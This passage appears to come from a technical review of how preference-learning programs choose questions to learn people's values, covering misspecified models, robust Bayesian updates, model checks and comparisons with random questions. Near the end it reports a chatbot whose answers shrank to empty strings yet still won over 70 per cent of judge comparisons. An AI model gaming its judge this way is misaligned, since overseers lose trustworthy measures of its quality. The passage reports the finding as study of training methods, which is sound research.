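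Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is a reasonable description of the game, because participants already knew what every coin and move was worth and learned from the training which question to answer about those values. Similarly, a patient might be told that a pain scale refers to the worst pain of the past week. For futures, it would help to tell raters whether to judge how good a world is or their own willingness to bring it about.

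Nobody tells raters the true value of a future. Suppose we train them to score futures by adding up attributes, because the program's hypotheses are weighted sums. A rater who thinks long life is good in a free society but bad in a prison state will learn to leave that judgment out of their scores. Their answers will become more consistent, and the value model will predict them better, including any we hold back for testing. The training will have succeeded by every measure the program has, even though the scores now omit something the rater cares about.

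We could train a random half of the raters and compare the two groups. If training only reduces noise, the trained raters should be more consistent, but their estimated relative weights should be about the same on average as the untrained raters'. If the relative weights differ, we still need to find out whether training corrected an oversight or imposed a new view. We could check by showing trained raters some choices where the two groups' models disagree, explaining both sides, and asking again a few weeks later without the scoring rule in front of them. If they go back to their old answers, the training probably taught them the method's values rather than their own.

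## What happens when the rater's values lie outside the hypothesis space?

Expected information gain measures how much the listed hypotheses disagree about an answer. If they all predict the same answer, the gain is zero, even when they are all wrong. Rainforth and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods capture uncertainty within a model but not uncertainty about whether the model is correct. Experimental design is especially sensitive to a wrong model because the program uses the model twice, first to choose the questions and then to interpret the answers.

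The wrong noise level described in the last section makes the program give too much weight to answers. A hypothesis space that leaves out the rater's values does harm even if the rater is sincere and consistent and the program is set to the correct noise level.

### Welfare and freedom

Suppose a value model scores each world by V = aW + bF, where W is welfare and F is freedom. On both scales, 0 means none and 1 is the highest level any country has reached. The program has to learn the weights a and b. But the rater thinks welfare and freedom are each worthless without the other, and their true value function is 4WF, which no choice of a and b can reproduce.

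We write each world as (W, F) and consider two questions about welfare:

- The free-worlds question compares (1, 1) with (0, 1). Both worlds have freedom, but only the first has welfare.
- The unfree-worlds question compares (1, 0) with (0, 0). Neither world has freedom, and only the first has welfare.

In the model, the difference in score is *a* for both questions. Every hypothesis therefore gives them the same answer probabilities, so they have the same expected information gain, both at the start and after any set of answers. But the rater's scores differ by 4 between the free worlds and by 0 between the unfree ones. Under the logistic model, the rater picks the world with more welfare 98 per cent of the time when the worlds are free and 50 per cent of the time when they are unfree.

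The value of a that fits best depends on how often the program asks each question.

| Share of free-worlds questions | Rater picks more welfare | Best-fitting a |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 4.00 |
| 90% | 93% | 2.65 |
| 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 |

With enough answers, the posterior converges to the value in the last column. The same happens with b, where the questions compare (1, 1) with (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (0, 0).

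If the program asks about each good only when the other is present, it learns a = b = 4 and predicts nearly every answer it has collected. It then gives a score of 40 to (10, 0), a world with ten times the welfare of any present country and no freedom, and 8 to (1, 1). The rater gives them 0 and 4.

If the model asks both kinds of question equally often, it learns a = b = 1.05. The rater is almost certain to pick more welfare in free worlds and chooses at random in unfree ones. The model can't represent this difference, so it fits a noisy rater who picks more welfare 74 per cent of the time in both. It now scores (10, 0) at 10.5 and (1, 1) at 2.1, so it still ranks them in the wrong order.

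Neither posterior looks uncertain. After 1,000 answers, half to each question, the standard deviation of a is only about 0.07. Another question of either kind would yield an expected gain of less than a thousandth of a bit, so a program that stops when the expected gain is low would stop here.

A comparison of (10, 0) with (1, 1) would expose the error at once, since the rater picks (1, 1) 98 per cent of the time. But a model that has learned a = b = 4 gives that choice a probability of about one in 80 trillion. The comparison therefore has almost no expected information gain under the model, so there is no reason for the program to select it.

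An optimiser would run into the same error. Suppose it can divide ten points between welfare and freedom, and sampling noise has left the model with a = 4.1 and b = 3.9. The model gives 41 to (10, 0) and 40 to (5, 5), so the optimiser chooses (10, 0), a world with no freedom. The rater gives that world 0 and gives (5, 5) 100.

### Which wrong model does the program learn?

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with an example in which the truth is y = x² plus noise, but the model assumes a straight line through the origin, y = βx. Measurements near x = 1 then give a slope of about 1, and measurements near x = 10 give a slope of about 10. If the model had been y = βx², both sets of measurements would have given a β of about 1. In this example, unrepresentative measurements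 distort the result only when the hypothesis space doesn't contain the truth.

Sloman and colleagues measure how wrong a hypothesis space is by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true outcome probabilities and those of the best-fitting hypothesis. In the welfare example, this divergence is 0.26 bits per question if both questions are equally common in the target set. In simulations with linear models, the bias was worse when the divergence was larger, and milder when the model assumed noisier observations. They found the same pattern in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

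Adding unnecessary terms to a hypothesis space does not make it misspecified in this sense. When the truth was a quadratic curve, a straight line was the wrong model but a cubic was not, because a cubic whose cubed term has a coefficient of zero is a quadratic. A useless term therefore only means that the program needs more answers, but leaving out a term that matters causes a bias that more answers won't remove.

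Sloman and colleagues show that in linear regression with a known noise level, the best next measurement doesn't depend on the results so far, so the program can't adjust its questions in response to the ratings. Rainforth and colleagues add that the information gain is always highest at the extremes of the inputs. Suppose a rater scores worlds out of 100, and their ideal population is 5 billion. They dislike an empty planet and one with 10 billion people equally. A program that assumes the score changes linearly with population asks only about populations of 0 and 10 billion, gets the same score for both, and concludes that the rater doesn't care about population.

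Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the resulting error into three parts. Let f\* be the rater's true value function, f̄ the best one in the hypothesis space, and f̂ the one the program learns. The average squared error on the target set is then

E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)].

The first term comes from the hypothesis space, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second measures how far the learned function is from the best available one. The third, which Tang and colleagues call error (de-)amplification, is positive if the two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative if they tend to cancel.

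We can calculate these for the welfare example with a target set of four equally common worlds: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The best additive model has a = b = 1.33.

| Questions asked | Learned a and b | Total error | Due to the hypothesis space | Due to the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each good only when the other is present | 4.00 | 12.00 | 1.33 | 10.67 |
| Both kinds equally | 1.05 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 0.12 |

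The third term is zero in both rows, as it always is when we compare weighted sums with the best-fitting one. In more complicated models it can be large, and either positive or negative.

Asking both kinds of question equally often therefore removes nearly all the avoidable error on these four worlds. But representative questions reduce error only on the kinds of options they represent, and the model is still wrong by 10.5 points (a squared error of about 110) on (10, 0), which isn't one of the four.

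### Missing features, failing concepts and agreeing networks

A model can also lack a feature that the rater cares about. Suppose a rater is indifferent to world government but gives surveillance a weight of −3. The model has a feature for world government but none for surveillance, and in the query pool every world government uses surveillance and no independent state does. The program then learns a weight of −3 for world government. It will penalize a world government that respects privacy, and it will give independent states the same score whether or not they use surveillance.

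The designer could vary surveillance separately, so that it appears equally often under both kinds of government. The weight on world government would then move to about zero, which is correct. But the model would treat the rater's dislike of surveillance as noise, so surveillance would still not affect its scores.

Other features work well only in familiar worlds. The attribute "the government is elected" has a fairly stable meaning as long as each person has one mind and one vote. But if minds can copy themselves, a candidate could win by making a million copies of themselves and having them all vote. The government would still count as elected, so the model would add the usual points, even though a rater who values elections because they let people remove bad rulers would add none. No single weight is right for both kinds of world, and questions about familiar worlds can't reveal the problem.

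Neural networks don't need a list of attributes, and they can represent functions like 4WF. But an ensemble of networks estimates its uncertainty from disagreement, and its members may have too much in common to disagree. A designer who wants to save computation often gives every member the same pretrained language model and trains only a small final layer for each. The score from member i is then

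sᵢ(x) = wᵢ · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the language model produces for description x, and wᵢ is the member's own list of weights. If φ produces the same numbers for two descriptions, each member gives them equal scores, whatever its weights. A thousand members would agree as perfectly as ten. The program would treat this agreement as knowledge and wouldn't ask about the pair, although the rater might care a great deal about the difference.

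Networks with separate representations can also share a mistake, as we saw with ReQueST, but they don't all have to be right for the program to choose a useful question. Suppose ten networks each assign a probability of 0.95 to one of two answers. The estimated gain is zero if they all assign it to the same answer, but 0.30 bits if just one of them assigns it to the other.

### Values and surface features

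How a learner generalises matters most when two explanations fit the ratings equally well. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how language models generalise in this situation. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI assistants. The user always preferred, for example, an assistant that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. The model then had to predict which assistant the user would choose when the styles were swapped, so that the one that avoided harm was informal and the fair one was formal.

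The values came from two established lists, the philosopher W. D. Ross's moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values. The surface features included the form of address and whether an assistant adapts to its user. People had rated preferences about these features as shallow, with neither option clearly better.

A model that ignored the examples and guessed would follow the value half the time. The nine models followed it 30 per cent of the time on average, and each scored significantly below half. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason in writing first lowered the average to 25 per cent, and explicitly telling them to follow the user's deeper value raised it only to 33 per cent. The rate varied by value, from well under 30 per cent for keeping promises to 51 per cent for tradition.

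The value and the style always occurred together, so the examples supported both explanations equally, and these figures don't show that the models drew a wrong conclusion. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the choice based on values isn't always the reasonable prediction. Human participants correctly predicted 91 per cent of choices, but the researchers had first told them which value the user preferred, so their task was different from the models'. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and learned only from examples in the prompt, so newer models, or models trained on the ratings, may behave differently.

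The experiment does show that these models have a strong tendency to rely on the surface feature when the ratings don't settle which feature matters. If the good worlds in the query pool happened to have warm descriptions, a value model built on one of these models might learn that the rater likes worlds described in warm language.

More ratings of the same kind don't help. The models followed the value 31 per cent of the time after the fewest examples and 30 per cent after 40. As with the two moral views in the common trolley cases, "the user cares about harm" and "the user cares about style" predict the same answer to every such example, so each example gives 0 bits of information about which is true. A single example with the style swapped gives 0.71 bits if the user gives the expected answer 95 per cent of the time. Choosing questions by information gain is therefore a good way to separate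 values from surface features if both hypotheses are on the list and the pool contains swapped cases.

The experiment also gives indirect evidence about ensembles. Pairs of models gave the same answer to 74 per cent of the questions, whereas two models that each followed the value on a random 30 per cent of questions would agree on only 58 per cent. Even models from different developers agreed on about 72 per cent. An ensemble of several companies' models would probably have more varied errors than one with a shared representation, but all its members would still share some errors.

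### Trusting every answer less

One group of remedies keeps the hypothesis space and weakens the effect of each answer. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace Bayes' rule with

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−ω × loss)

where the loss measures how badly a hypothesis predicted the answer, and ω sets how much the program learns from it. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, this amounts to raising that probability to the power ω, and ω = 1 gives Bayes' rule again. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses give an answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Bayes' rule raises the first hypothesis to 0.95, while ω = 0.6 raises it only to 0.85. The program also uses the weaker update when it calculates the expected gain, so it may choose different questions.

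Barlas and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks. In the one closest to value learning, the program chose ten pairs of baskets of goods and asked an agent which basket in each pair it preferred. With ω = 0.6, predictions were good whether or not the model of the agent's answers was correct. In another task, the program had to locate two hidden objects. When some measurements were corrupted, ordinary experimental design failed, but the generalised method found both.

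In a drug-dosing task, this protection made the generalised method learn more slowly than the ordinary one when the model was correct. With the wrong model and ω = 0.2, the version that raises probabilities to a power made worse predictions as data came in. A different loss did better there, but it couldn't be used for the baskets because it requires differentiating the probability of the outcome. Barlas and colleagues have no established way to choose ω before the experiment.

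Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, arrive at a similar update from a game. The program chooses how to select its questions. An imaginary opponent then chooses the true behaviour of the world so that the program learns as little as possible, but may not move further than a fixed distance from the assumed model. The program picks the questions that do best against this opponent. The solution raises each answer's probability to a power α between 0 and 1, with a lower α for a larger permitted distance. When α is close to 1, the robust gain of a question is roughly

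I − (1 − α)/2 × variance of the information gained

with information in natural units instead of bits. The program therefore prefers questions that are reliably informative to those that would teach it a lot in some cases and little in others.

The tests covered a straight-line regression and an A/B test, which divides people between two options to compare success rates. In both, the real data had the average the model assumed but were more spread out than it assumed. The table shows the error in the estimates.

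| α | Regression, random designs | Regression, chosen designs | A/B test, random designs | A/B test, chosen designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary method) | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.115 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

In the regression, choosing the designs brought nearly all of the improvement, and making the choice robust added little. In the A/B test, choosing the designs hardly helped until the method was also robust.

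These experiments mostly concern outliers and wrong noise levels, where the model has the right general form. Neither method would fix the welfare example. Raising every probability to the same power multiplies the log-likelihood by a constant, so the same weights still fit best. With ω = 0.6, a thousand answers count as six hundred, and the posterior settles on the same wrong weights a little later. The program still gives the free-worlds and unfree-worlds questions the same score, because it calculates the score from answer probabilities, which are identical for both.

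Allowing for a larger error doesn't solve this. In the unfree worlds, the rater's coin toss is 1.9 bits away from the prediction of a model with a = 4. A good question might be one to which two equally likely hypotheses predict opposite answers with 95 per cent reliability. An opponent needs a budget of only 1.2 bits to destroy all the information in that question, by making the rater toss a coin whatever their values. A program that allowed for an error as large as our rater's would therefore calculate an expected gain of zero for most questions. Abdulsamad and colleagues prove that the robust gain of every design falls to zero as α does, and they describe α as a subjective choice about how far to trust the model.

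### Asking questions that separate models

If we can name an alternative to the additive model, we can choose questions to test one against the other. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose two criteria for this purpose. Expected discriminatory information measures how well an experiment would detect that the model is wrong. Expected generalised information gain measures how much a program would learn if it used one model while another was true:

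EGIG = E[log P(X | Y) − log P(X)]

Here X is the unknown quantity and Y is the result of the experiment. The program calculates both probabilities with its own model, but the average is over results from the true model. The average can be negative, which means the experiment would mislead the program. In the earlier example, a program that assumes 95 per cent reliability when the rater's true reliability is 70 per cent loses 0.35 bits per answer.

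The true model is unknown, so Catanach and Das suggest either listing some plausible alternatives or testing how much the result changes when the assumed model changes slightly. Their examples were two physical systems, a mass on a spring and an F-16 aircraft.

Suppose we think 4W + 4F and 4WF are equally likely. The table shows how much we would learn about which is right by asking each question.

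| Question | P(picks first world) under 4W + 4F | P(picks first world) under 4WF | Information about which model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) or (0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.26 bits |
| (10, 0) or (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 bits |

The comparison of (10, 0) with (1, 1), which was pointless under the additive model, is now by far the best question. A program could also learn the weights of a larger model, V = aW + bF + cWF, which contains both functions. The free-worlds and unfree-worlds questions would then have different information gains, with no further change to the method, because their score differences would be a + c and a, respectively.

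Rainforth and colleagues explain that, in theory, a later Bayesian analysis with a correct model isn't misled by data that a program chose with a wrong one. But the old ratings may still not be enough to fit the larger model. If the program asked about each good only when the other was present, the ratings show only that a + c = 4 and b + c = 4, which leaves three unknowns in two equations. The functions 4W + 4F and 4WF both satisfy these equations, so only the prior can favour one over the other until someone asks a new question.

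This remedy can correct a very large error, but only after someone describes the alternative. Suppose the rater's true value is 4 × min(W, F), so that a world is only as good as the scarcer of its two goods. This matches 4WF on every world in the table, so the program would accept 4WF with high confidence. But the two functions rank some other worlds differently. For example, 4WF gives (1, 9) a score of 36 and (2, 2) a score of 16, while 4 × min(W, F) gives them 4 and 8.

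### Noticing that nothing fits

A program can also look for signs that none of its hypotheses is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) does this for robots that learn from people's demonstrations or from being pushed off their path. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, and the arm has no feature for its distance from the laptop, an ordinary method still looks for the weights that best explain the push, and may infer that the person wants the arm closer to the table. The paper proposes that the robot first estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains the push, and learn less from the push when the explanation is poor. It demonstrates the approach on an arm with seven joints.

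This limits the damage from an input that the robot can't explain, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person meant. It also works only if the poor fit is visible, and in the welfare example a simple check would miss it. After equal numbers of both questions, the model predicts that the rater will pick more welfare 74 per cent of the time, which matches the rater's actual choices.

Other checks would find the error:

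- Divide the answers by an attribute that should make no difference. With 50 answers to each question, the model expects about 37 choices of more welfare in free worlds and 37 in unfree ones, but the actual numbers will be about 49 and 25.
- Repeat some questions on different days, as when estimating the noise level. The model expects two answers to the same question to agree 62 per cent of the time, but this rater's will agree 73 per cent of the time on average. A rater who is more consistent than the model predicts is probably following a rule that the model lacks.
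- Record how surprising each answer is. If a model with a = b = 4 sees the rater choose (1, 1) over (10, 0), the surprise is 46 bits, while a slip that happens once in a hundred questions is worth less than 7.

To find out what the model is missing, the designer could show the rater the badly predicted pairs and ask them to explain their choices. A rater who says that there is no point in being healthy in a prison is suggesting the term WF. For a feature that is harder to define, such as dignity, raters could sort a set of worlds by how much of it they contain, and a program could learn the feature from the sorted list. A language model could suggest further candidates. The designer then fits the larger model and checks whether it predicts new answers better.

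The new answers are essential because a long list of candidates will always contain some that seem to help by chance. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If the designer tests each combination with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, about 13 useless ones will pass.

Unlike a weaker update or a test between named models, adding features can correct large errors that nobody described beforehand. But it works only if the rater has already answered a question that the old model gets wrong. If the rater has answered questions only about free worlds, there are no badly predicted pairs to investigate.

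### Keeping some questions random

For this reason, a designer might reserve a share of the questions, say 20 per cent, for pairs drawn at random from the target set. A theorem by Tang and colleagues helps explain why this is useful. Under certain conditions, including a finite hypothesis space, their upper limit on the error is proportional to

C = the largest value of (frequency in the target set / frequency among the questions)

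over all the options. If some kind of world makes up 20 per cent of the target set but only 1 per cent of the questions, C is at least 20. If the program never asks about that kind of world, C is infinite and the theorem gives no protection. When a share ε of the questions comes at random from the target set, every option appears at least ε times as often among the questions as in the target set, so C is at most 1/ε. Reserving 20 per cent therefore keeps C at or below 5.

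Suppose a program asks 200 questions about welfare. It selects 160 itself, all about free worlds, and draws the other 40 at random, half of them about unfree worlds. It learns a = 2.65, so the fitted model is still far off. But the model predicts that the rater will pick more welfare in about 19 of the 20 unfree worlds, and the rater does so in only about 10. This mismatch on the random questions reveals the missing term. The designer can also give the random questions more weight when fitting the model, to match the target set. This would bring a down to 1.05, the best compromise the additive model can reach for these questions.

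The drawback is that most random pairs provide little information about the weights. If the hypothesis space was right, the rater has spent a fifth of their time mainly confirming it. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement directly with human raters, although Keswani and colleagues have simulated moral choices in which the model is wrong.

Tang and colleagues built a more refined version into their acquisition function, which scores each question on how informative it is, how well it represents the target set, and whether its effect on the model is likely to offset the model's bias. In their experiments, it did better than methods that considered only informativeness, representativeness, or both. But in Barlas and colleagues' comparison, it did worse than most methods at locating objects, even with a correct model, and made much larger errors than the others in the drug-dosing task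 when the model was wrong.

Both approaches require examples from the target set, and when that set consists of futures, nobody can list it in full. If all the available descriptions have W and F between 0 and 1, the rater will never see (10, 0) in a random question.

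## Does choosing questions by information gain beat asking at random?

Random questions are useful for finding out that a model is wrong. They also take the least computation, since the program can draw them without a posterior, and the rater never has to wait for the next one. A method that chooses questions has to beat random ones to justify the extra computation and any delay.

Several of the experiments described earlier didn't compare information gain with random questions. The 2019 user study with robots compared it only with volume removal, and the transfer experiments compared new criteria with parameter information. The mini-golf study did include random questions, and the chosen questions did better. Since then, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) has made the comparison with recorded robot movements, and *Random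 Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has made it in chatbot training. Two sources from earlier sections also report such comparisons.

| Study | Options | Who answered | How the program chose | Answers | Chosen questions against random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-golf study (2020) | Shots by a robot | Ten people | Information gain | 15 | Better |
| Shin and colleagues | Clips of recorded movement | A program that knew the true rewards | Information gain or disagreement | About 10 to 200 | Usually better with ensembles, usually worse with dropout |
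| Keswani and colleagues | Lists of 3 to 15 features | Simulated raters | Information gain or nearest tie | 5 to 50 | Better when the assumptions held, otherwise mixed |
| *Subspace Inference* | Clips of recorded movement | A program that made some errors | Information gain | 60 | Better for three of five learning methods |
| *Subspace Inference* | Clips of recorded movement | Crowd workers | Information gain | 60 | No better |
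| Oh and colleagues | Chatbot answers | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Entropy and margin | 10,000 | No consistent gain |

### Simulated moral preferences

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who make moral choices, such as which patient should get a kidney. Each simulated rater had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature, and each feature ranged from 1 to 10. After a rater answered up to 50 comparisons, the program predicted their answers to 1,000 more. The results are averages over 50 raters.

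To choose each question, the program either drew a pair at random, picked the pair with the highest information gain from 1,000 fresh random pairs, or picked the pair that its current estimate put closest to a tie. It trained the same kind of linear classifier on the answers from each method, so any difference in accuracy came from the questions. When the simulated raters met every assumption, choosing by information gain and choosing the closest pair both beat random questions in every case.

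The researchers then broke the assumptions one at a time. First, they changed the rater's values after 10, 20 or 30 answers. Some raters switched to using a single feature, either their most important one or a random one. Others started with one feature and later used them all, and the rest switched to entirely new weights.

With five features, information gain still worked well after these changes. When raters began to consider only their most important feature after 10 answers, it overtook random questions within about 10 more answers. When raters switched to new weights, this took up to 20 answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both ways of choosing questions often did no better than random for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Milder changes, in which raters still considered their four most important features, caused much less trouble.

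The outdated answers held back all three methods, but only the two that choose their questions also used those answers to pick new ones. Suppose a rater's first 20 answers show that they don't care about surveillance, and then they start to care. A program that chooses questions by information gain is unlikely to ask about surveillance again, while random pairs will keep including it. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first answers or giving them less weight. This helps if early answers are the unstable ones, but it wastes good answers from raters whose values were stable all along.

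Next, the researchers gave raters values that the linear model couldn't represent.

| What the model lacked | Information gain against random questions after 30 answers |
|---|---|
| If-then rules, simulated with shallow decision trees | Slightly better with many features, equal or worse with few |
| Interactions between pairs of features | Better if there were far fewer interactions than features |
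| Some of the features that the rater used | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |

A rater with an if-then rule might, for example, give a patient extra priority for being over 50 but not care about their exact age. In this test, information gain did better relative to random questions when there were more features, but it did relatively worse with more features when values changed. So the number of features alone doesn't determine which method is better.

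Random questions may have had an advantage in these tests. The 1,000 test pairs probably came from the same distribution as the random questions, which would make those questions representative of the test set. Random questions would lose this advantage if people used a value model for futures on worlds unlike those in the query pool.

Keswani and colleagues also tested two kinds of noise. Response noise adds a random amount to the difference between the two scores, so it mostly affects close calls. Preference noise slightly changes the rater's weights at random for every question. Under response noise, choosing by information gain beat asking at random even when the noise was strong. At a noise level of σ = 2, it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. Choosing the nearest tie lost its advantage as response noise grew. At almost every level of preference noise, neither method beat asking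 at random.

Part of this contrast may come from the scale of the noise. With five features, a rough calculation shows that response noise with σ = 1 reverses about 6 per cent of the answers to random pairs, while preference noise with σ = 1 reverses about 21 per cent. A more basic difference is that response noise has a fixed size, while preference noise grows in proportion to how much the two options' features differ. The program can therefore reduce the effect of response noise, but not of preference noise, by choosing pairs that differ a lot.

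Real people's answers in the kidney study showed signs of both kinds of noise. If most of the variation in their weights between sessions reflects real changes in those weights, the simulations suggest that choosing questions by information gain would be little better than asking at random.

### Better questions or a better learner?

Robot experiments should be a favourable case for information gain, because a program can supply answers that fit the response model. Shin and colleagues had a program compare short clips from existing recordings, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. They then trained a robot on the rewards learned from these comparisons, using only the recordings. They represented uncertainty about the rewards with either an ensemble of neural networks or dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to get varied predictions. They chose questions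 either by information gain or by disagreement, which is how evenly the sampled networks split over which clip was better.

With an ensemble, information gain led to better robots than random questions on 10 of the 16 sets of recordings, and disagreement did so on 14. With dropout, information gain beat random questions on only 6. Each result is an average of just three runs. In a task about merging traffic, random questions scored 110 and ensemble disagreement scored 89, where 100 is the result of training on the true rewards. These scores contradict the paper's conclusion that ensemble disagreement outperformed random questions on all five main tasks.

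The most useful finding was that, on many of these recordings, a robot trained with a reward of zero everywhere did about as well as one trained on the true rewards, because it mostly learned to imitate the recorded behaviour. Tests on those recordings can't show which questions are good. Shin and colleagues therefore picked five tasks in which the rewards clearly mattered. Information gain with an ensemble beat random questions on three of these and lost on two.

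*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* describes a better way to represent uncertainty, called PreferenceEKF. A small network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 weights. To record how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights are related, a program would need a table of 29 million numbers. PreferenceEKF avoids this by learning only 200 numbers:

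1. Train the network briefly on eight answers, and save its weights at 200 points along the way.
2. Find the main directions in which the weights moved. Any version of the network is then described by a list z of 200 numbers, one for the distance along each direction. The full list of weights is θ = Az + θ₀, where A holds the directions and θ₀ is the network at the end of step 1.
3. Start with a bell curve over z.
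4. Before each new answer, predict its probability. Afterwards, shift z in proportion to the difference between the answer and the prediction. The shift is larger when z is more uncertain and smaller when answers are noisier.
5. Narrow the bell curve to reflect what the answer has taught, and go back to step 4.

The last two steps are an extended Kalman filter. "Extended" means the program replaces the curved logistic formula with a straight line near the current estimate, which keeps the posterior a bell curve. Each update uses only the newest answer, while the other methods in the comparison retrain on all the answers so far. The program can draw any number of sample networks from the bell curve, so it can estimate information gain without training several networks.

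The paper compares PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 simulated tasks. Each method received 60 answers, about 5 to 15 per cent of them wrong. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, an ensemble took about five times as long, and a Monte Carlo method took 13 hours. When all the methods chose their own questions, PreferenceEKF predicted held-back answers better than three of the others and about as well as the Monte Carlo method.

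These gains are over other learning methods, not over random questions. The next table shows how much each method improved when it chose its questions by information gain instead of at random, measured by the average quality of its predictions over the whole session.

| Learning method | Improvement over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
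| Monte Carlo on the last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from choosing questions, but it still scored 0.05 below PreferenceEKF when both used chosen questions. PreferenceEKF lost only 0.01 when its questions were random, so it still beat the ensemble with chosen questions by about 0.04. In these tests, switching to a better learner that was already available improved scores more than choosing better questions did.

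The paper also tested all five methods on real preference labels from crowd workers. None of them predicted the answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. The paper attributes this to differences in the workers' preferences, since the methods assume a single rater. That may be right, but people's answers could also depart from the logistic model in other ways, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Any value model that learns from pooled ratings could have the same problem.

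Better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour either. When the researchers trained robots on the rewards learned by each method, the robots performed about equally well.

### Chatbot answers

Oh and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. In each round, the chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, the program chose pairs of answers, and an automated judge picked the better answer in each pair. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

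In the alternative to random selection, the program first kept the prompts for which the chatbot's own probabilities had the most entropy. From these it took the pairs with the largest margin, the difference between the chatbot's own scores for the two answers.

This rule doesn't maximize information gain, and its second step can reduce it. If the estimated difference in score is 4, the model gives one answer a probability of 0.98. The entropy of that prediction is 0.13 bits, so the judge's answer can provide at most 0.13 bits of information on average. A large margin can be useful when the chatbot is confidently wrong, but choosing by information gain would usually favour pairs whose winner is harder to predict.

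The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained chatbot to the one it started from. Across 27 combinations of task, judge and chatbot, the rule's average win rate was higher than random selection's in 10 and lower in 17. One of the largest gaps was in a task about avoiding harm, where a chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters won 85 per cent of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66 per cent after training on pairs chosen by the rule. Each cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds with random selection.

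A chatbot can also win comparisons while losing its abilities. In one run, the average answer length fell from 206 characters to zero. All 16 answers sampled at the end were empty, but the judge still preferred them to the original chatbot's more than 70 per cent of the time.

The selection rule sometimes seemed to prevent such collapses. In the task about avoiding harm, random selection lowered a two-billion-parameter chatbot's average score on general tests by 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, while the rule changed it by less than half a point. Those large average drops probably came from one or two failed runs out of three. But in a general instruction task, the rule lowered another chatbot's score by 9 points, while random selection raised it by 1. With a different judge, two chatbots lost more than 9 points under both methods. The rule might prevent collapses in some fragile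 cases, but three runs per combination are too few to rely on that.

Oh and colleagues think choosing helped so little because the chatbot's own answers are already varied and relevant, so it can learn something from most pairs. They tested one rule on chatbots with at most 7 billion parameters, and no person answered the questions. The experiment is good evidence against spending 20 times the resources on this rule. It is much weaker evidence about information gain in general, especially when answers come slowly from people.

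### How much could the best questions save?

If the model is right, we can use theory to estimate how large the savings might be. Zhao and Jun study label complexity, which is the number of answers a program needs to identify the winner of every pair with a given confidence. Most earlier guarantees describe the worst case, but theirs depends on the rater's actual weights, so the guaranteed number of answers is smaller for an easy problem.

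Let z be the list of differences in features between two options, and θ the rater's true weights, so that z·θ is the difference in score. Let λ be the share of the questions that the program spends on each pair, and H(λ) the average information that an answer gives about the weights. The main term in the number of answers is then

ρ = min over λ of max over z of [zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (z·θ)²].

This is the square of the ratio described earlier (a pair's uncertainty divided by its true difference in score), calculated for the hardest pair when the questions are spread in the best way. If every score difference were half as large, the program would need about four times as many answers.

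In one of their examples, each of d questions depends on its own weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A program designed to make every estimate equally precise needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while one designed to find the winners needs about d + 1/ε². With 20 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 answers against 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Random questions would also need about 2,000, because only one in twenty concerns the difficult weight. Questions chosen for information about the weights would need about as many. After n answers about one weight, another answer to the same question is expected to give about 1/(2n) natural units of information about it, whatever the weight is. The program therefore keeps returning to whichever question has the fewest answers, and ends up asking them all equally often. The large saving in this example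 comes from choosing questions for information about the winners instead of the weights.

Zhao and Jun's practical method subtracts the size of the estimated difference from its margin of error and selects the pair with the largest result for the next question. In the earlier example, the pair estimated at 3 ± 2 scores −1 and the near-tie at 0.2 ± 0.5 scores 0.3, so the method selects the near-tie. They report that their methods needed fewer answers than existing ones on synthetic data and on real preference datasets.

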